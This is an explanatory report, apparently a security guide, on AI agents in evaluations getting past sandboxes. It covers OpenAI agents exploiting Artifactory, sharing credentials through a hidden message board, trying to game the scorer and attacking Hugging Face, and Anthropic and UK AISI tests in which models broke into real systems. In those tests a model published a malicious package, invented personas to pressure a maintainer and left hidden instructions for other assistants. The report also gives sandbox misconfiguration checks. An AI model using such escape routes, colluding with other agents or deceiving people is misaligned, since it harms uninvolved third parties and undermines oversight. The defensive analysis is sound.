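The message board let agents in one run build on discoveries from another. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected records. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help others.

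Software could also have passed between runs. In one run, the agent exploited a vulnerability in Artifactory to replace the cached copy of a trusted test image with one it controlled. A later run that requested the trusted image could have received that agent's code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to get Artifactory to load easier versions of their own test programs, but never saw them succeed.

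On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read. They used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. Destroying the earlier agents' containers would not have prevented this, because the key material was in the cache.

Training also connected separate runs. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. The training used reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts change the model's weights and so affect how it behaves in later runs. OpenAI found that agents shared data without permission increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the model. It thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea. Deleting the notes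 could not undo that training, so OpenAI stopped using the model and restricted access to its weights.

### Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and failures of procedure

| Cause | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Vulnerability | Gave agents internet access and administrator control |
| One credential for many runs, with permission to write | Misconfiguration | Let agents create the first message board |
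| Shared storage that accepted folders without a login | Misconfiguration if a setting allowed it, vulnerability if the design forbade it | Let agents create the second message board |
| Cluster accounts with too many permissions | Misconfiguration | Helped agents go from one machine to control of OpenAI's research cluster |
| A publicly known kernel flaw that OpenAI had not patched | Vulnerability, left open by a failure of procedure | Let agents escape from Artifactory's container to the machine beneath it |
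| Warnings in late May and on 27 June that led to no effective action | Failure of procedure | Allowed the activity to continue |
| Resuming tests before understanding the message board | Failure of procedure | Gave agents another chance to communicate |

The shared credential was a deliberate choice, but it counts as a misconfiguration because it made the boundary weaker than OpenAI intended. The kernel flaw and the excessive permissions contributed to the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, which OpenAI says was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI described the kernel flaw as very recent, so the patch may not have been long overdue.

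In an update of 28 July to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) attributed the agents' internet access to a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. This is accurate but omits the weeks in which agents communicated using only the access that OpenAI had given them. Even if the package service had been fully patched, agents could still have used the same credential to exchange messages through it.

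JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws a different lesson, that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. It reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That count evidently starts with the July outage, since agents had been exploiting flaws in Artifactory since May. The speed made little difference here, because agents were back on the internet within two days of the repair, using another vulnerability that nobody had known about. JFrog itself notes that a leftover upload credential can serve as shared memory for agents, a problem that patching cannot solve.

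flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a security blogger's critique of the talk, argues that OpenAI rebuilt the service but left the models able to write to it. OpenAI's later report supports this criticism. The blogger also faulted OpenAI for discovering the message board only through an outage. On this point the report suggests a different failure, because staff had seen signs of the board in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI had evidence of the problem, but nobody with the necessary authority and understanding stopped the runs.

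The vulnerabilities and the message board made each other more dangerous. The board let agents share the vulnerabilities and credentials they found, so each agent did not have to discover them for itself. Without the vulnerabilities, the agents could still have exchanged answers, but they would have had much more difficulty reaching the internet. The procedural failures were probably the easiest to avoid, since stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have required no new technology.

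### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement said they were looking for the test's solutions, and its technical report also describes them as trying to find answers online. Wijk and colleagues found that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to generate the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If this is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

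OpenAI's first statement also said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later chronology shows that Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face found the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security alerts, then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's early disclosure mentioned access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report adds the four private code repositories.

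METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and confirmed the central finding that supposedly isolated agents communicated through Artifactory. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's cluster or the planned repairs. Evidence about those comes mainly from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

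### Repairs and independent layers

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required every run in the container service to use a microVM, and initially denied all outbound network access. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from the service. Removing Artifactory dealt most directly with the message board, because agents in separate microVMs could still have exchanged notes through Artifactory.

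OpenAI's longer-term design has two layers of network isolation for risky code, one at the sandbox and another in the infrastructure of the whole cluster. If an agent takes over its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still block it. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop runs and compromised services from changing their own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public entry points that might have exposed part of the container service to the internet.

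Two layers provide much more protection than one only if they can't fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a package service also has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw, and that this flaw would let the agent bypass both layers. The chance that the agent gets out is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.9999), or about 1 in 100. That is about the same as the risk with one layer and no package service, and it stays that high until the operator removes the service or puts it behind a separate boundary.

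OpenAI's plan therefore requires isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services. It bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. If several runs use that cache, it will need the separation between runs that Artifactory lacked.

OpenAI also now requires the staff on call to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is developing tools to stop all runs of a given type at once. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

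The repairs slowed research. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some advanced workloads that could run code or access the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

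The plan also includes continuous testing, in which OpenAI's own models try to break the boundaries, because a later change could reopen a closed route. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. It also reported that the testing agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks. These failures were of the same kinds as those in July.

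In November, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* linked this to the July incident, in which isolated environments alone had failed to contain highly capable models.

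## Common misconfigurations and how to check that a boundary is enforced

OpenAI's shared package credential connected runs that were meant to be separate, even though the agents at first exploited no software flaw. Other boundaries fail the same way, because a setting leaves open a route that the operator believed was closed. These faults are usually easy to fix but hard to notice. An agent works just as well, and often better, when part of its sandbox is missing, so no error message appears.

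### Misconfiguration, vulnerability and intended access

A vulnerability in the sandbox software can leave an operator with no boundary even when the settings are correct. Anthropic publishes the sandbox technology behind Claude Code as a separate tool, the sandbox runtime. According to *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no allowed domains. An operator who wanted no network access could therefore have had an open connection until they updated the software.

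A misconfiguration is a setting that makes the boundary weaker than the operator intended, even though the software works as documented. For example, Claude Code's sandbox can let commands use chosen Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on one machine. A developer might allow Docker's socket so that the agent can start a test database. But any program that can use this socket can have Docker start a container with any of the host's files attached. Anthropic warns that allowing the socket effectively grants access to the host. Removing it from the list of allowed sockets fixes the problem.

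Operators also grant some access on purpose. A coding agent has to write to the repository, and the files it reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox, as Anthropic notes in its guide to sandbox environments. If a hostile page leads the agent to damage the code, no patch or change of settings would have prevented it. The operator can only narrow the task, review the result or accept the risk.

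Claude Cowork's leak through Anthropic's own domain falls between a misconfiguration and a vulnerability. Anthropic had allowed the domain on purpose and the proxy checked destinations as designed, but the boundary was weaker than Anthropic intended, which fits the definition of a misconfiguration. Cowork could not work without the domain, so no setting would have fixed the leak, and Anthropic had to change the software as it would for a vulnerability.

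Whether a weakness is a software flaw or a misconfiguration determines who has to act. Automatic updates and vulnerability databases deal with software flaws, but no update will remove a Docker socket that a developer added.

### Recurring misconfigurations

| Intended boundary | What weakens it | Consequence | Standard repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox cannot control the host | Administrator privileges, the Docker socket, device files or broad writable folders | The code can alter the host, or leave something there that runs later | Use an ordinary account and attach only what the task needs |
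| The agent can use only the services its task requires | Long-lived keys in environment variables or readable files | Any program in the sandbox can copy a key and use it until someone revokes it | Issue short-lived, narrow credentials, or placeholders that an outside proxy replaces |
| The agent can contact only named servers | Outbound traffic left on, or a filter that programs can avoid | Private files can leave and hostile code can enter | Deny traffic by default and block direct connections |
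| The organisation's policy governs every session | A policy file that is malformed, missing or never delivered | Sessions run under weaker rules without a clear sign | Validate the file, inspect the loaded rules and refuse to start without them |
| The sandbox covers everything the agent does | A sandbox that covers only shell commands | Other tools act with the user's own access | Run the whole harness inside the boundary |

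Sandboxes often end up with excessive privileges because one task needed them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, advises operators to check permissions for each task instead of applying one permissive default to the whole benchmark. It also advises against running the agent as root, the Linux administrator account, or giving it access to the Docker socket or privileged devices.

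This advice is hard to follow when a project's tests need Docker. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic's manual suggests a setting that runs Docker commands outside it. The permission rules are then the main control on those commands, which can reach the host. A microVM with its own copy of Docker, such as the ones Docker Sandboxes provides, lets the agent use Docker without using the host's copy.

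Writable folders can also undermine a sandbox, for example if the agent can replace an installed program that the user later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox combines the lists of writable folders from the organisation, the user and the project, so each can add to what the others allow. By contrast, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, if an organisation supplies a list of writable folders, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, keeps a user's entry only if exactly the same path is on that list. An administrator who assumed that Claude Code worked this way would mistake the organisation's list for a limit on access, when users and projects can add to it.

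Credentials can reach the sandbox through default settings as well as mistakes. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, Copilot's command-line version has a setting, on by default, that lets sandboxed commands read developer tools' configuration, including stored registry tokens. Turning the setting off can break installations from private registries. Copilot also replaces Git and GitHub credentials with placeholders by default and can do the same for chosen environment variables, but this does not hide secrets in files. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* adds that a command loses this protection if the user approves running it outside the sandbox, where its environment can contain the real values.

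Agents sometimes use credentials they happen to find. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a preregistered test of four coding agents, in which OpenCode used an access token from the repository in all five of its runs without a rules file. After the OpenAI incident, *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) recommended short-lived, tightly limited tokens that can be revoked immediately. A short lifetime helps most with forgotten tokens like the one OpenCode used, which would probably have expired before an agent found it.

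By default, Claude Code's sandbox denies network access until someone allows a domain, while Copilot's allows outbound connections until someone restricts them. A developer who switches from Claude Code to Copilot and keeps the default settings therefore loses the network boundary. Assuming that the default blocks traffic also matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, where an operator may wrongly believe that a test range is offline.

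Empty allowlists are especially confusing because some block nearly everything and others impose no restriction, so administrators have to know which rule applies to each list. In Copilot's command-line version, adding the first allowed host blocks all hosts that don't match, apart from some local addresses. Deleting that entry empties the list and makes other hosts reachable again, unless another rule blocks them. For MCP servers, GitHub blocks all but the built-in servers if the allowlist is empty, but allows all servers if there is no allowlist.

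The protection a setting gives can also depend on the operating system. On macOS and Linux, Copilot's sandbox blocks direct connections that bypass its proxy. On Windows, it relies on programs to use the proxy, so the same list of hosts gives weaker protection.

### Policies that never take effect

A program has to find and parse a policy file before it can enforce anything in it. A missing comma can make the whole file unreadable, and the program may ignore a misspelled setting as unrecognized. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an October 2026 article by the consultancy Convective, reports that GitHub released a validator for Copilot's settings the month before. GitHub said this was because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

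When a program cannot read its settings properly, its response determines whether the mistake is dangerous. Some programs fail closed, which means they refuse access when they cannot determine the policy. Anthropic's sandbox runtime refuses to start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. If the usual file does not exist, the runtime starts with strict built-in limits, and Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. Copilot's command-line version has a setting that bans its bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. If it does not recognise the setting's value, it logs the problem and applies the ban.

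A correct file can also fail to reach the user's machine. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) reported that changes to Copilot policies were not reaching some enterprise users. It described newly permitted models failing to appear, which did not weaken security, but a delayed restriction would have left access open. GitHub added tests and alerts.

GitHub (2025) fixed an earlier fault that sometimes let an organisation enable a Copilot policy that its parent enterprise had left unconfigured. Unconfigured policies then defaulted to disabled. GitHub did not change policies that organisations had already enabled, to avoid disrupting their work, so administrators still had to look for them.

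If its sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the operating system is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without one. This can happen on recent Ubuntu systems, whose security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. A developer who reads the warning and continues has granted access on purpose, but a company that requires sandboxing and keeps this default has misconfigured Claude Code. The company can fix this by changing one setting so that Claude Code stops instead. Users of the coding tool Cursor described a similar fallback in the support forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, and some reported that the sandbox worked in the editor but not in the command-line version.

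Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can look like policies too, but no mechanism outside the model enforces them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested what a rules file adds at a security boundary. Behind an enforcement gate, agents tried to cross in only 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it. A script error also left the gate on at the network boundaries in both conditions, so the test cannot show whether the file would have stopped agents on its own there. With the file, one agent's score on the tests also fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

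### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Its file-reading and editing tools run inside Claude Code itself, and Anthropic says permission rules control them instead. MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says commands on Windows run unsandboxed unless the user runs Claude Code inside the Linux environment that Windows provides.

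A rule's effect can therefore depend on where the operator writes it. Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so a permission rule that bans reading a file applies to both the file tool and shell commands. According to Anthropic, a ban written only in the sandbox settings applies only to shell commands. With that ban alone, the hostile page in the bug-fix example could lead the agent to open the credentials file with the file tool, even though a shell command to print it would fail.

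Copilot's local sandbox had a similar limit at first. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) described the first release as focused on shell commands, with broader isolation to follow. In the command-line version, the sandbox now also covers local MCP servers by default. However, *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a page on a personal website, notes that the built-in file tools still run inside the unsandboxed program. Their own code applies the policy, and the operating system does not enforce it.

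An organisation's policy may not cover every product, just as it may not cover every tool. GitHub (2026) warned in July that in any version of Copilot outside the policy, someone could install an unvetted plugin or run a command that the policy would normally block. Coverage still varies between the two environments where Copilot runs cloud tasks. The MCP server allowlist also does not apply to servers that a repository defines in its own agent profiles, although an administrator can use a firewall to block the addresses those servers need.

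The standard fix is to put the whole harness inside one boundary. A container or virtual machine can do this, and so can Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses the same operating-system features as the built-in sandbox. Hooks, file tools and local MCP servers are then subject to the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work and considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own.

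### Project settings that act before the user consents

The three early reports about Claude Code describe a fault in which a project's files took effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Several public vulnerability records describe the same type of fault, but Anthropic has not said which records correspond to those reports.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code versions before 1.0.39 let a project run code through plugins for Yarn, a package manager, before the user accepted the trust prompt. The flaw affected machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a more general fault in the trust prompt, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. In both cases, the user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder.

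The third record, NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, explains that a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Versions earlier than 2.0.65 began sending requests to that address before displaying the trust prompt, so an attacker's server could receive the user's access key. The project did not need to run any code, so a reviewer who searched it only for suspicious programs would have missed the problem.

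The Yarn case suggests that Anthropic's common fix, delaying project settings until the user accepts the prompt, must also cover any other program that reads the project's files. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat three operations as they would requests from the internet: opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections.

The repair restores the user's choice but does not make the settings safe. A user who accepts the prompt out of habit still lets a hostile hook run, possibly outside the sandbox. The hook can do much less damage if the whole harness runs in a disposable virtual machine without real credentials.

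### Model files and datasets that run code on loading

Some model files contain both weights and instructions for rebuilding the model. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. When Python loads a pickle file, it follows the instructions one at a time. Some import a function by name, and others call it with values from the file. Complex models need both, but an attacker can use them to run a system command when the victim merely loads the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving models that allow code injection, including joblib and dill.

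Safer formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, restrict a file to data in a fixed layout. The loader reads this data into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. This removes the risk of code execution built into the format, but someone may still have trained the model to misbehave.

Pickle remains common despite these alternatives. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025) found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version too. A developer who picks a repository because it offers safetensors therefore still has to check that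 their software loads the safetensors version.

Restricted loaders and scanners are two common defences for someone who needs to use a pickle file. A restricted loader permits only approved functions, but it also rejects legitimate models that use other functions. PickleBall's loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. A scanner inspects the file without loading it and reports anything suspicious. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or about 25%. Users who see false alarms that often learn to ignore the warnings. Qin and colleagues' own scanner reduced the rate to 0.7% and caught all 92 malicious files, on a benchmark they built themselves.

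Scanners can also miss an attack if they read a file differently from the software that loads it. Isolation does not depend on recognising the attack, so an operator can load the file in a disposable sandbox that has no credentials or network connection, save the weights as safetensors and copy out only the new file. The copying program should confirm that the new file is in safetensors format, since code in the sandbox could have produced anything.

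Datasets need similar treatment if the software that loads them runs scripts supplied with the data. Plain tables avoid this. An operator who has to run a dataset's script can run it in a disposable sandbox and keep only the resulting records. A server that processes other people's datasets, like the one agents used to enter Hugging Face, should not hold credentials for the rest of the company.

### How common these faults are

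Kapner and colleagues made one of the most careful measurements. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, analysed public GitHub repositories that contain configuration for coding agents. Of 2,660 assembled setups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of three problems:

- 260 named an MCP package without fixing its version, so a later start could run different code. This was 24.5% of the setups that configured MCP servers.
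- 67 approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as any Python program.
- 101 contained skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts) that approved tools too broadly.

These figures describe what the files declare, and the researchers did not measure what any agent could do. A broad approval may be harmless inside a strong sandbox. The sample also over-represented repositories that advertise their agent tooling and excluded private ones.

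The study shows that a second automated check can repeat the first one's mistake. The scanner classed one approval pattern for the search command "find" as permission to run any program, and a second program written to verify the scanner gave the same result. Both were wrong, because Claude Code makes an exception for the dangerous forms of that command. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. The same research team had written both programs, so the matching results were weak evidence.

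*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. The estimate for agent files rests on 31 confirmed cases and a program that Madatha calls fragile. About 3% of the files contained text resembling a credential. The firmest result was that, after adjusting for forks (linked copies of a whole project), 10.1% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. A mistake in a popular configuration can therefore spread to projects whose developers never examined it.

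None of these studies reliably measures how often sandboxes in actual use are misconfigured. The pickle survey is a sound count of files in popular new repositories, but it does not show how people load them. Measuring enforcement would require testing agents as they run on many organisations' machines, and few organisations would share such sensitive results.

### Testing a boundary from inside

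An operator can test a sandbox by attempting forbidden actions from inside it. Convective recommends having the agent try to read a denied folder, contact a blocked domain and use a credential it should not have, and saving these tests in a script. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* tells administrators to verify controls in the programs and environments that developers use.

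A refused request is weak evidence that a boundary works unless the same request would succeed without it. If the forbidden file doesn't exist or the test server is offline, the request fails whether or not the sandbox works. The operator should create the file, confirm from outside the sandbox that the server answers, and try one permitted file and one permitted server from inside. If the permitted requests fail too, the refusals may come from a broken sandbox rather than an enforced boundary.

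Each route across a boundary needs its own test, because a shell command and a file tool may be under different controls. Running a fixed script is better than asking the model to try, since the model might decline and leave the boundary untested. For a file tool or an MCP server, the harness has to make the call itself, and the operator should check that the boundary blocked the call, rather than the model declining to make it.

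The harness's own reports help an operator check the sandbox, but only some show whether it is active. In the Copilot app, the summary of configured policy does not confirm that the sandbox is running. In the command-line version, one command shows whether the current session is sandboxed, and another lists the paths and network settings in force. Changes to the app's file, network and credential settings take effect in a running session only after it restarts, so a test run before the restart can give the wrong result.

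Monitoring from the host is not a substitute for checking the boundary itself. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork's local virtual machine, their security software showed only a single opaque process, because the isolation that contained Claude also hid its activity. Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring.

Markers can reveal leaks that nobody thought to test for. A marker credential is a fake key that grants no access and raises an alert if anyone tries to use it. A marker string is unique text that an operator can search for in places where it should never appear. After Anthropic's exercise with the malicious pasted prompt, staff shared the prompt in an internal Slack discussion, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack, so they added a marker string to show whether any agent had picked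 up the prompt. An alert is strong evidence of a leak, but an attacker may copy a key and never use it, so a lack of alerts is only weak evidence of safety.

Tests go out of date when the software or its defaults change. According to Convective, from 22 October 2026 Copilot features that an enterprise leaves unconfigured follow the enterprise's global default. Less than a year earlier, the same unset option defaulted to disabled. Operators should repeat the tests after every change to the policy, harness or operating system, and set important options explicitly.

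Failing closed protects the system between tests. Copilot can block all use of the model and its tools if it cannot enforce a required sandbox, but the administrator has to turn on a second setting besides the one that requires sandboxing. Another setting makes Copilot download the current policy at each start instead of using a saved copy. If the download fails, the affected features stop working, so developers cannot use them offline. This download setting also has to reach the machine through device management or a local file before the first session, because Copilot cannot apply a setting it has not yet downloaded.

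### A checklist for the bug fix

For the developer whose repository contains the hostile documentation page, the checks might be:

- Update the harness, then read the project's settings, hooks and MCP declarations in a plain text viewer before opening the folder with the agent.
- Start a new session and compare the folders, servers and credentials it reports with those the bug fix needs.
- Put a marker file outside the repository and try to read it through the shell, the file tool and each MCP server. All should refuse.
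- Try to contact a working server that is not on the allowlist, through the proxy and directly, and try to look up its name. Then download a package from the approved mirror to confirm that permitted traffic works.
- Look for real keys in the environment variables and the repository. Remove them, and leave a marker credential in the repository.
- Try to upload a harmless change to another branch. The broker should refuse it.
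- Make a copy of the policy file unreadable and start a test session with it. The session should stop before it runs any command.
- After the task, review the changes from outside the sandbox, including any hooks or new repositories. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime does not extend its automatic protection to repositories that the agent creates during the session.
- Repeat the refusal tests after any update or change of policy.

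## Model tests connected to the internet by mistake or by design

An operator who never tests a sandbox from inside may not learn that it is open until an agent has used the opening. Anthropic found out this way in July 2026, when it reviewed tests of its models' hacking ability. That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in similar tests. In both cases, models acted against real people or organisations uninvolved in the tests.

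### Why developers test with safeguards off

A test of hacking ability has to run without the classifiers that normally screen a released model's requests, because they would end the test early. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers on three of the test transcripts, the instructions described an attack, so the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens.

The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, by any method it can find. The models in Anthropic's tests had their normal safety training but no classifiers or live monitoring against misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this setup is safe only if the environment contains the model. The sandbox and network limits have to stop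 anything harmful the model tries.

These exercises also put unusual pressure on a sandbox. They reward a model for persistence and for finding ways around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-ins.

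All six runs used environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected. Anthropic's July report attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, without saying which of them should have closed the connection. It adds that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

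Each incident involved a different model, and the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it found the real company online, broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop for that reason.
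- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.
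- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the machine was real and had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's replays of the research model's run supported this caution. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

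Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that result in September and disclosed a fourth incident that the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfigured harness prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's system. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as severe.

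### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where models practise attacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It turned off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. This proportion is not comparable with the far lower one in Anthropic's July review, because the review covered many models and tasks and counted only break-ins.

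Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer and left hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

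AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, but the internet connected the runs to each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GitHub served much the same purpose as the package service in OpenAI's incident, except that anyone could read it.

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

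### AISI's follow-up on the models' reasoning

During the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They summarised the run up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, producing a summary like those agents work from during long tasks. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it about the situation.

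With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when performing the task, it attacked in every trial even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, though people who use coding assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

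Five of the six other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The results depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

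These trials all began with the attack already under way, so they are better evidence of how readily a model continues a harmful plan than of how often it would start one.

### Whether these were escapes

Strictly speaking, an escape means getting past an isolation boundary meant to contain the program, usually by exploiting a flaw. OpenAI's agents did this when they used previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package service to reach the internet. AISI says its incident was not an escape, because it had allowed the internet access and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. Anthropic likewise says its models used an open path.

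However, the agent could not always reach the internet directly from the machine where it started. Mythos 5 got there with credentials it found, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. Finding credentials and moving between machines are normal parts of a capture-the-flag exercise, so neither model had to break a rule to get out. An operator who tested only the starting machine might have concluded that the environment was offline. A proper check has to cover every machine and credential that the exercise lets the agent obtain.

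A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented either organisation's incidents. The failures were elsewhere:

| Safeguard | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of the network | Neither company confirmed that the environment was offline | The network worked as AISI intended, but AISI had not reconsidered the risk as models improved |
| Limits on scope | The prompt did not say which systems were permitted targets | Neither the prompt nor the network adequately limited what agents could do online |
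| A task the agent can complete | Some targets became unreachable during the run | In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed |
| Monitoring | Nobody noticed until Anthropic searched old transcripts, about seven months later in one case | General security monitoring raised an alert after about three days |
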